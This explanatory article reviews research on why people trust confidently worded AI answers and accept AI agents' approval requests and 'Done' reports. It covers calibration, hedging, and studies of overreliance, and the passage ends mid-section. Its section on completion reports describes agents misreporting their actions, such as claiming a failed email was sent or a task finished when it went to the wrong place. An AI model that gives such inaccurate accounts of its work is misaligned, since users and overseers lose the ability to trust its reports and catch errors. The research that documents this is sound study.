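# Why people trust confident AI answers and accept AI confirmations of actions

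## Trust, reliance and the confirmations an AI gives

Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have long studied when people accept what an automatic system tells them or does for them, and when they should not. The question now extends to AI systems, which often answer questions in a confident tone regardless of how likely they are to be right. Many now also act for their users, by sending mail, buying things or deleting files, and describe those actions in ordinary prose. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept an answer or action that is wrong, or rely on the system more than its accuracy and the stakes warrant.

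A household example illustrates most of the problem. A user has an AI assistant with access to their mail, calendar and payments. It drafts a dinner invitation, writes "Katherine" for "Catherine", and counts eleven guests in a list of twelve. The user shrugs and corrects both errors. Later that evening the assistant sends a message: "I will cancel the duplicate subscription; nothing else is affected. Approve?" The user approves, and a moment later the assistant reports that it is done.

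The user caught the two small mistakes by looking at the page. The user cannot tell from the chat window whether the subscription was a duplicate, whether anything else depended on it, or whether it has now ended.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the AI will do what they want. The most common definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which adds that the situation must be uncertain and the person vulnerable, meaning they stand to lose something if the expectation fails. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed 83 papers with experiments on trust in AI. Only 22 defined the word, in eleven different ways, and ten of the 22 used Lee and See's definition. By that definition, the cancellation tested the user's trust, but the guest list hardly did, since a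 misspelled name causes only a moment's embarrassment.

Reliance is behaviour in which a user acts on an AI's output, or lets the AI act, instead of checking the work or doing it themselves. Compliance is the narrower behaviour of following the request in a particular message, here by pressing "Approve". The terms are easy to confuse because someone who presses the button and leaves the AI to work unchecked has both complied and relied, and probably trusts the assistant too.

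Trust, reliance and compliance can occur separately. Suppose a user thinks the assistant is perfectly able to handle subscriptions but leaves its message unanswered because the account belongs to their partner. This user trusts the assistant but neither relies on it nor complies with it. A second user doubts that the assistant can handle the provider's website, presses "Approve" to clear the message off the screen, and then cancels the subscription by hand. This user complies without trusting or relying on the assistant. A third user has stopped opening bank statements because the assistant has raised no alarm about them. This user relies on the assistant every month although it has asked for nothing, and may do so for lack of time, without thinking highly of its abilities.

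Some people rely on sources they distrust and avoid ones they trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026), eight computer science graduate students said they used AI heavily despite doubting its accuracy, and avoided asking the teaching assistants they trusted for fear of looking incompetent. One student called AI "terrible at math" but also described it as the only option at two in the morning. Eight interviews cannot show how common this pattern is, and the study relied on the students' own accounts of their habits rather than on observation.

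*Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023) reports that a standard questionnaire on people's disposition to trust did not accurately predict whether they would comply with an AI, but their early compliance did predict their later compliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and point out that high trust, even when it leads to reliance, does not show that a person can tell the system's right advice from its wrong advice and act on the difference. Researchers call this ability appropriate reliance. People fall short of it by accepting wrong advice, known as overreliance, or by rejecting right advice.

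Papers define reliance and compliance in different ways. In research on alarms, Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separated compliance, which is acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, which is taking no precautions while it stays silent. (The user with the unopened bank statements relies in this sense.) *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (2023) uses reliance for delegating a task and compliance for accepting an output. Vereschak and colleagues define reliance as following a recommendation and compliance as asking for one, but swap the two meanings when discussing experiments. There is also a philosophical objection to speaking of trust in machines at all. Annette Baier held that we merely rely on a stool to bear our weight, and that it has not betrayed us if it breaks. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020)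 still uses the word "trust" for AI because people attribute intentions to AI systems, although the systems have none.

### How "Done" and the action come apart

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the conversation so far, it computes how likely each possible next fragment is, selects one, adds it, and repeats. Developers set these probabilities by training the program on very large amounts of writing. The program's output is text, which cannot by itself carry out an action such as cancelling a subscription.

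Developers build agents to turn a language model's text into actions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an agent as an entity based on a language model that perceives its context, makes decisions and takes actions in response. An agent acts through tools, which are functions in other software that do things such as send mail or charge a card. A tool call is a structured piece of text that names a tool and supplies the details it needs. The developer Anthropic states in its documentation, *How tool use works*, that "the model never runs anything on its own." AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the same arrangement for the models it hosts.

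To cancel the subscription, the assistant's application might first send the model the conversation and a list of available tools, such as one that lists subscriptions and one that cancels them. The model produces a tool call with an identifier for the subscription. The application reads the call, contacts the provider and adds the reply to the conversation. The model then continues with either another tool call or text for the user. When it produces only text, the loop normally ends and the user sees "Done."

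The model produces the cancellation request and the later word "Done" as separate outputs. The provider's reply is part of the text that the model continues, which makes an accurate report more likely, but the loop doesn't check the report against the reply unless a developer adds that step. Without it, the model can produce "Done" after an error message, a call with the wrong identifier, or no call at all.

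*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for risky behaviour by agents, has its annotators judge an agent's action and its later report separately. In one example, an email tool returns a failure, but the agent tells the user that the email was sent. In another, three files upload and two fail, but the agent reports that all five uploaded. In a third, the agent tries to edit a title using an account with read-only permission. The system refuses the edit, but the agent reports that the title has changed. The attempted edit and the false report are separate faults at different steps.

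A false "Done" can be hard to catch when the agent has done a lot of genuine work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations between programmers and agents, describes one such case. A user asked an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposal to merge someone's changes into a shared project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the result to the main project instead of the contributor's own copy, which the pull request drew on. The user found out only because the pull request's page still showed conflicts.

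An agent can also do a task correctly and then misreport it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that correctly created four new task files but reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when the directory held 10. They conclude that success at a task and accuracy in reporting it are separate properties, and they found unsupported claims in more than a third of the reports they sampled.

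### What the user accepts

An answer is a claim about how things are. "You are paying twice for the same film service" is true if the provider's accounts show two live subscriptions of the same kind, whatever the assistant writes. The user sees only the sentence, but the facts it describes can already be checked, and a wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it. The claim about eleven guests was also an answer, and the evidence against it was on the same screen.

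An approval request describes an intended action and asks the user to allow or refuse it. An assistant might write, "I will cancel the duplicate subscription; nothing else is affected. Approve?" This request contains three claims. The first is that the subscription duplicates another. The second is that the assistant will cancel it, which comes true only if the tool call contains the identifier of that subscription and no other. The third, that nothing else is affected, is a prediction about the provider's systems, and it is wrong if, for instance, the family's stored films or a child's profile belong to the cancelled subscription. Approving the request permits the action but does not make these claims correct. The user usually can't see the identifier, and some of the claims depend on events that haven't happened yet, so even a diligent user can check the first claim fully but the third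 only partly.

A completion report is the agent's statement that it has done something. If the task was to cancel a subscription, "Done" is true if the right subscription has ended. A careful reader will also want nothing else to have changed, since the user approved the action on that understanding. Approval requests and completion reports are together called action confirmations. Checking before approval can prevent damage, while checking afterwards can establish more because there is then an action record, which is the log or changed system state that shows what happened independently of the agent's words. For the subscription, this would be the provider's account page or the log of tool calls and replies.

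Those two records can disagree. A log may contain the reply "request received" while the account page still lists the subscription as active, and the account page is better evidence of whether the user will pay next month. A genuine record can also be about the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported a software fix as "deployed and healthy" in live use, based on a real health check, but the check had examined the previous version and the new one had not started.

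### Automation before language models

Researchers first studied these problems in aircraft, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into four categories. Use is choosing to switch a system on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting a system that could have helped. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without regard for how the remaining human operators will perform. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm never misses a fault and sounds falsely on only one in a hundred days without a fault. If a real fault occurs one day in a thousand, about ten of every eleven alarms are false, and operators learn to ignore the alarm.

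Lee and See's 2004 review made trust central to explaining how people rely on automation. Its examples include the pilots of an Airbus A320 who let the autopilot fly them into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who followed a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also include paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that worked. Lee and See argued that trust should match what a system can do, and they called trust that exceeds its capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust". They called the match "calibration", a word that research on language models more often uses for the match between stated confidence and accuracy. In their terms, a person whose trust has high "functional specificity" has separate expectations for each of a system's functions. The user with the dinner invitation would then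 judge the assistant's spelling and its handling of subscriptions each on its own evidence. Besides the track record, such a person would also want to know how the system works and what its designers meant it for.

### When the machine began to talk

Lee and See recognized that people respond to computers socially. They cite experiments in which dominant users preferred software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred software that used "Perhaps you should do this". Those phrases were scripted for a narrow program, whereas a language model produces fluent sentences on any subject. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes the older problem of overreliance harder in several ways. Earlier studies mostly concerned decisions with a clear right answer, but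 a long reply can be partly right, or a matter of opinion. A model's skill in many subjects can make it seem skilled in all of them. The model also states fabrications in the same assured prose as facts, so its style gives readers little help in telling them apart.

Agents use that same prose to report their actions. The *Royal Majesty*'s crew had a coastline and other instruments to look at, but a programmer who hands a job to an agent and comes back an hour later has only the agent's report to go by unless they open the files. Yang and colleagues judge that this report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work, though they did not measure this.

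Involving people earlier does not fully solve this problem. A study by He and colleagues gave 248 participants an agent for simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the experiment varied how much people took part in each stage. Their involvement helped to fix faulty plans and errors in execution, though it made the plans worse on some tasks. It did not make their trust match whether the tasks were done correctly. The researchers suspect this was because the plans seemed plausible even when they were wrong.

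## How sure an AI sounds and what listeners infer from it

A user who cannot check an answer on the spot can still notice how sure it sounds. The household assistant might write "You are paying twice for the same film service" or "I think you may be paying twice for the same film service." The user's accounts are the same in both cases, but most people would act sooner on the first sentence. Acting sooner makes sense only to the extent that the assistant's wording matches how likely it is to be right.

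### Internal, expressed and perceived confidence

Researchers can measure a language model's internal confidence, or how strongly it favours an answer, using the probabilities it assigns to the next fragment of text. For a multiple-choice question, they read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and scale them to add up to one. For a short written answer, they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability of "true". Chat windows do not normally display this internal confidence.

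Expressed confidence is the degree of certainty that an answer's wording conveys. It can be a number, as in "80% sure", or a phrase. Linguists call phrases such as "I'm certain" strengtheners and phrases such as "maybe" weakeners, or hedges. A plain statement such as "It's Nouakchott" contains neither.

Perceived confidence is how sure the AI seems to the listener. It differs from how much the listener believes the answer, since someone who knows the capital of Mauritania can tell that an AI sounds certain and still know that it is wrong. In some experiments, researchers ask people how sure the AI seemed, and in others they ask how likely its answer is to be right.

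*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented example to show how far a reader's estimate that an answer is right can exceed the model's. The model assigns a probability of 0.46 to its answer to a multiple-choice question, then writes an explanation for it. A reader who sees only the explanation puts the chance that the answer is right at 0.95.

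### Calibration

An AI is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right. Suppose a user asks an assistant ten quiz questions. The assistant marks five answers "80% sure", and four of them are right. It marks the other five "20% sure", and one of them is right. This assistant is calibrated, although it got only half the questions right. If another assistant gives the same answers but marks them all "90% sure", it is just as accurate but overconfident by 40 percentage points.

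Researchers usually summarize such gaps with the expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. The calibrated assistant scores 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.2| = 0. The overconfident one has a single group and scores |0.9 − 0.5| = 0.4.

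Calibration is not enough to make confidence useful. An assistant that marked all ten answers "50% sure" would also score zero, but the user couldn't tell which five to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with a statistic called the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For the assistant that used both 80% and 20%, the right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs, equal confidence in 8 and lower confidence in 1, which gives an AUC of (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.8. An assistant that sounds equally sure of everything scores 0.5, the same as chance.

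### Why models sound sure

People who are unsure usually say so, so a sentence without a hedge sounds like knowledge. In the first large test of this, most model answers had no hedge. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave 284 exam questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, using 49 different prompts. With the basic prompt, only 5% of answers contained any wording that expressed certainty (a strengthener) or doubt (a weakener). Asking the models to explain their thinking raised this to 16%, and asking them directly to say how certain they were raised it to 65%. Across all the prompts except the basic one, 20% of answers contained strengtheners and 14% contained weakeners.

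AI models sound overconfident partly because of how developers train them after the initial training on large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to a question and choose the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like it. If raters mark down "I think it's Nouakchott" against "It's Nouakchott", training will gradually remove the "I think", whatever the model's internal confidence. Zhou and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of training and examined the raters' choices. They identified the training as a key contributor to overconfidence and found that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

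Steyvers and colleagues suggest another mechanism as a conjecture. A model writes its answer before its explanation, and each new fragment has to fit the text already there. Once the text contains "The answer is C", the most likely continuation is an argument for C, even if the model gave C only a slightly higher probability than B. They compare this to how people think better of an option after choosing it.

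Asking an AI to state its confidence as a number does not reliably show how accurate it is. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (2025) describes a test in which Google's Gemini had to identify 20 Pictionary-style sketches. It predicted that it would get about 10 right and got fewer than one on average. Afterwards, it estimated that it had got more than 14 right. This is an extreme case, from a task the model was very bad at.

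### How often sure-sounding answers are wrong

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, 47% of answers with strengtheners (phrases such as "I'm certain") were wrong, compared with 68% of answers with weakeners (phrases that express doubt). Random guessing among four options would be wrong 75% of the time. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but a user who acted on every answer with a strengthener would have been wrong almost half the time.

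*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) repeated the measurement in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The researchers gave 7,494 exam questions in each language to OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and told the models to express how certain they were. Native or advanced speakers then rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and a program trained on those ratings scored Llama's phrases. Across languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one.

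Judging whether strong wording was a useful signal requires comparing a model's strongly worded answers with all of its answers, which those averages do not do. The table makes this comparison using the error rates that Rathi and colleagues report.

| Language | GPT-4o: all answers wrong | GPT-4o: strongly worded answers wrong | Llama 3.1 8B: all answers wrong | Llama 3.1 8B: strongly worded answers wrong |
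|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 11% | 41% | 38% |
| French | 24% | 16% | 63% | 63% |
| German | 22% | 15% | 77% | 77% |
| Japanese | 23% | 15% | 69% | 70% |

When GPT-4o used strong wording, its answers were somewhat more accurate than its average. The smaller Llama model's strong wording was almost unrelated to accuracy. In German, the Llama model did no better than guessing, and it used "definitely" as often with guesses as with other answers.

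Each model's wording also varied by language. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty were weak, while in Mandarin 80% were strong, which matches linguists' findings on how speakers of those languages talk. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong most often in Mandarin, 18% of the time.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their error rates are out of date because current models get far more exam questions of this kind right. But higher accuracy does not by itself make a model's wording a better signal of which answers are correct. If a model is right 95% of the time and sounds sure every time, listeners still can't tell from its wording which 5% of its answers are wrong.

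### Confidence as evidence

The confidence heuristic is psychologists' term for the habit of treating a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. Listeners who apply it to an AI assume that confident speakers are right more often than hesitant ones, so they infer that an AI's answer is more likely to be right if it sounds confident.

People are typically more confident when they are more likely to be correct, as Colombatto and Fleming (2026) note in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. But how much a confident tone should change a listener's mind depends on the speaker. By Bayes' rule, the listener should start with the odds that the answer is right before hearing the tone and multiply them by a ratio. The ratio is how often this speaker sounds sure when right, divided by how often they sound sure when wrong. If the speaker sounds sure of everything,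 the ratio is one and the tone should not change the listener's estimate.

In the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, strengtheners such as "I'm certain" appeared in 17% of wrong answers and, by a rough calculation from the published averages, in about 24% of right ones, a ratio of about 1.4. Hearing one should have raised a listener's estimate of the chance that the answer was right from about 45% to 53%. The figures in the table imply a rise from 81% to 89% for GPT-4o in English and no rise for the smaller Llama model in German.

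Among people, confidence is a sign of accuracy partly because speakers who are confident and wrong lose credibility. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues showed this with mock testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). A confident witness began with more credibility than a hesitant one. When an error in the testimony came to light, witnesses who had been sure of the mistaken detail lost more credibility than those who had not, and the less confident witness could then seem more credible. The participants seemed to judge how well each witness's confidence matched the facts. Speakers who expect to be judged this way have a reason to hedge when in doubt.

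Sah, Moore and MacCoun, in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013), found that confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility when people could see their record. When the record was unavailable or people had to pay to see it, confident advisers kept their influence whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in paying to see the record.

People using an AI are usually in the same position as those who could not see the record. They ask for a capital city, a dosage or the meaning of a clause, use the answer and move on. If the answer was wrong, they may find out weeks later from a source that doesn't mention the AI, or they may never find out. Nobody in a chat window has the job of exposing errors, as the opposing lawyer does in a courtroom. Many of the raters who shape a model's style have a similar problem, because they must choose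 between answers they may be unable to verify.

When people get prompt feedback, a penalty also appears with AI. Zhou and colleagues had groups of 25 people play 50 rounds of a trivia game with a fictional AI called Marvin. In each round, players saw Marvin's answer, decided whether to use it or look the answer up, and then learned whether they had chosen correctly. For one group, Marvin gave five wrong answers in a confident tone during the first 20 rounds, after which its wording was a perfect guide to its accuracy. This group scored lower than one whose Marvin was calibrated throughout, even in the later rounds. Users of everyday tools rarely learn within seconds whether they decided correctly, so the game shows what people can learn about an AI's tone under unusually good conditions.

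### What listeners add to the words

The argument's other premise, that this AI is confident, is often the listener's own inference. A plain statement doesn't indicate how certain the speaker is, but Colombatto and Fleming found that people infer a level of confidence anyway, and that they infer more for machines than for people.

In the first of seven experiments, 113 participants watched another agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the agent had seemed from 0 to 100. They believed they were watching a person in some blocks and a robot in others, but the same statistical model generated the choices and response times of both. On average, they rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46. A later version identified the agents only by the labels "computer algorithm" and "other person", without pictures, and participants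 still rated the algorithm higher, at 57 to 48. The gap was smaller, 63 to 59, in a general-knowledge task where the agent decided which of two countries had the larger population.

The label also affected behaviour. In another experiment, 52 people made their own choice about the images, saw an adviser's choice and could then change their mind. They switched to the algorithm's choice more often than to the person's, although the two were equally accurate.

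Colombatto and Fleming attribute the effect to prior beliefs about ability. They showed 57 people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and then a new set of choices in which both were equally accurate. People still rated the algorithm that had done better before as more confident (59 versus 55). When the task was to name the emotion on a face, which people may not expect machines to do well, the label made no overall difference. The effect also weakened as participants watched more choices, but it did not disappear.

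These agents only highlighted an option on a screen and wrote nothing, so the experiments show that a label can raise perceived confidence when there are no words to judge by. Chatbot users see both the label and the words, and these experiments didn't measure how the two combine. Participants also saw quicker choices as more confident. That makes sense for people, but speed may be a less reliable cue for chatbots because it also depends on things such as how busy their servers are.

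An AI label does not raise trust everywhere, either. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged comments that did or did not contain faulty reasoning. They trusted comments labelled as human (average rating 3.69) more than comments labelled as AI (2.88). This fits the result for emotions if people think of weighing an argument as a human skill. People can also resist a confident AI because of what it claims. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly rejected accusations the AI was sure of.

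Listeners notice some real differences between answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants rated correct answers as more confident than fabricated ones, and fabricated ones as more confident than refusals to answer. An AI that declines some questions may be applying a stricter standard to those it does answer, as a careful person does, but participants did not infer this. They rated its definite answers as no more confident than those of an AI that never refused.

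### How far belief departs from accuracy

Steyvers and colleagues measured people's trust in real answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. They chose 350 multiple-choice questions and 336 trivia questions so that the models' internal confidence ranged evenly from low to high. In the first experiment, 122 people each read the model's ordinary answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

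People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This was partly because the set included far more hard questions than a normal exam, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of them right. A reader who expected the models' usual performance would have guessed too high.

The selection less easily explains why readers struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence separated the two fairly well on these questions, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78, but the readers' estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. Most of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers to doubt was missing from the text that people read. Readers who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at spotting GPT-3.5's errors in it.

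In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations for another 179 people. For all three models, answers that began "I am not sure" lowered readers' estimates, "I am somewhat sure" raised them, and "I am sure" raised them further. People also believed answers with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, more than those with short ones of 24 to 34 words, and believed those more than a bare nine-word answer. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. An explanation's content and cited sources can also persuade people, but in this experiment greater length alone increased belief.

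The people in these experiments had little knowledge of their own to check the model's answers against. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%. Deferring to it was therefore reasonable, even though their estimates of its accuracy were too high. Someone who can't do better than the AI loses little by taking its answer, as long as a wrong answer has no serious consequences. The overestimate matters more when a person could look the answer up, ask someone else or decide not to act.

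Other experiments let people look up the answer instead of relying on the AI. In a version of the Marvin game without feedback, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people a question and only the opening words of Marvin's reply. People relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when those words expressed certainty, as in "I'm certain it's", and about 10% of the time when they expressed doubt. Plain openings such as "The answer is" also led people to rely on Marvin about 90% of the time, roughly as often as expressions of certainty did.

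Rathi and colleagues found lower figures with a similar task and more people, 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages paired with English. Participants relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Japanese-English bilinguals also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, presumably because "I think" is so common in Japanese that it signals little doubt. GPT-4o's more frequent hedging in Japanese therefore did not protect Japanese speakers from its mistakes.

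Rathi and colleagues multiply the rate of reliance by the rate of error to estimate how often a strongly worded answer would be both wrong and accepted. The estimate is 7% for GPT-4o in English, 12% for GPT-4o in Japanese, and 55% for the smaller Llama model in Japanese. It is accurate only if people are as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. That was necessarily true in this task because participants never saw the answers, but a reader who sees "the capital of France is Lyon" may well reject it. The error rate also comes from exam questions, while the reliance rate comes from obscure geography. The percentages are therefore better for comparing languages and models than for predicting what will happen to a particular user.

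*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) suggests that most users do not notice when an AI's confidence is too high or too low. Only 26% of participants with an overconfident AI recognized it as overconfident, and 29% of those with an underconfident AI recognized it as underconfident. Most thought the confidence was about right. Participants with the overconfident AI had a misuse rate, a measure of overreliance, of 41%, compared with 28% for those with a calibrated AI. The AI's help improved accuracy by 7 percentage points in the overconfident group and 12 in the calibrated group.

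### When low confidence hides a right answer

Making AI systems sound less sure might lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, and an early experiment on hedging gave this idea some support. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. The gain seemed to come from people accepting fewer of the wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

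A hedge also makes people doubt answers that are right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm that can do. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five options each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI described as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answer. The advice was right for ten of the puzzles (50%), while people working alone in a pilot study got 26% right. For eight puzzles, the confidence fitted the advice, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. For seven, right advice came with low confidence or wrong advice with high confidence. For the other five, the confidence was moderate.

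When the AI expressed more confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw its advice. When it expressed more confidence in its wrong answers, their accuracy rose by only 2 points, even though the AI was right far more often than they were.

Some people accepted wrong advice, and others rejected right advice. Among people whose first answer was right and who then saw wrong advice, the ratio of those who gave up their answer to those who kept it was 0.46 when the advice came with high confidence and 0.14 when it came with low confidence. Among people whose first answer was wrong and who then saw right advice, the ratio of those who rejected the advice to those who took it was 0.53 with high confidence and 5.96 with low confidence, which means most of them rejected the correct answer when the system was only "slightly confident"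 about it.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can both do harm, but on these puzzles underconfidence had the larger effect on what people did. This is perhaps because the puzzles were hard and people had already committed to an answer, so a hesitant adviser gave them little reason to change it. However, everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles rather than the confidence labels.

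Participants also rated advice as slightly more useful when its confidence matched its accuracy (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale). This suggests to Fregosi and colleagues that people sensed the mismatch without being able to name it. The level of confidence mattered more, with high-confidence advice scoring 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. A developer who judged an assistant by its users' ratings would therefore have a stronger incentive to make it sound sure than to match its confidence to its accuracy.

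Some researchers have argued that an AI should sometimes overstate its confidence. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) showed that people can do better with an AI that appears more confident than it is, because they tend to misread accurate probabilities. If listeners hear "70%" and act as though it were 55%, stating a higher figure may bring them closer to the right decision. This depends on knowing how a particular group misreads stated confidence, and the Japanese and English results suggest that this can vary by language. Fregosi and colleagues accept that exaggeration may help in simple settings, but warn against it where a wrong decision would be serious and users cannot see that the AI's confidence doesn't match its accuracy.

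## When reliance becomes overreliance

To find out whether people rely on an AI too much, researchers need to know which of its answers were wrong. The overreliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a user accepts. The underreliance rate is the share of its right answers that the user rejects. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the user accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. The user has accepted 90% of the answers overall, with an overreliance rate of 14/20, or 70%, and an underreliance rate of 4/80, or 5%.

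A 90% acceptance rate does not measure how well a user judges answers. The table compares three users who each accept 90 of the same 100 answers.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 14 | 70% | 5% |
| B | 80 | 10 | 50% | 0% |
| C | 72 | 18 | 90% | 10% |

User C accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and would do as well by rejecting every tenth answer without reading it. If all 100 of the assistant's answers had been right, a user who accepted 90 would have rejected ten right answers but would not have overrelied.

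The two rates together still don't show whether the AI helped. A user who accepts every AI answer has an overreliance rate of 100% and gets 80 answers right. That is a gain for someone who would have got 50 right alone and a loss for someone who would have got 95. Experiments therefore need a comparison with people working unaided.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) made that comparison in three experiments, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of the work, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem.

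The participants solved seven puzzles that each suggest a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it argue for the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and for the tempting wrong answer on the others.

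The first experiment had 359 participants, about a third of whom worked without the AI. Those who had the AI opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, an underreliance rate of 7% and an overreliance rate of 80%. Participants with the AI were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77 versus 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

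In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table shows the percentage of puzzles people solved. For the second experiment, the two AI columns cover only people who used the chat at least twice.

| Condition | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
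|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Second, no time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 33% | 71% | 12% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Time pressure lowered accuracy in every column, but frequent users who got right answers from the AI still did better in 30 seconds than unaided people with unlimited time. But participants chose how often to use the chat, so frequent users may have differed from the rest in other ways. Reward and feedback together led people to reject 42% of wrong AI answers, up from 20%. A large gap between the last two columns remained in every condition.

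The 80% overreliance rate probably overstates how much the AI changed people's answers. People without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer the AI argued for, so some people who appeared to follow the AI would have given that answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. But if the AI's right and wrong answers were equally common, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, slightly more than people without it.

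Surrender is also hard to distinguish from honest persuasion. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time, overruled it and got the puzzle right 20% of the time, and overruled it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. Shaw and Nave count the whole 73% as surrender, but that would include anyone who worked through the AI's explanation and found it convincing. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI followed wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test did so less often. This fits with low scrutiny but doesn't establish it. Shaw and Nave also write that surrender "is not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system with a better record may be the best policy.

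### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Someone who doubts an AI's answer and has no better one can decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI is available. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, most of them in the United States. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could write "I don't know" or leave any question blank. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, so language models tend to invent them, and the model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

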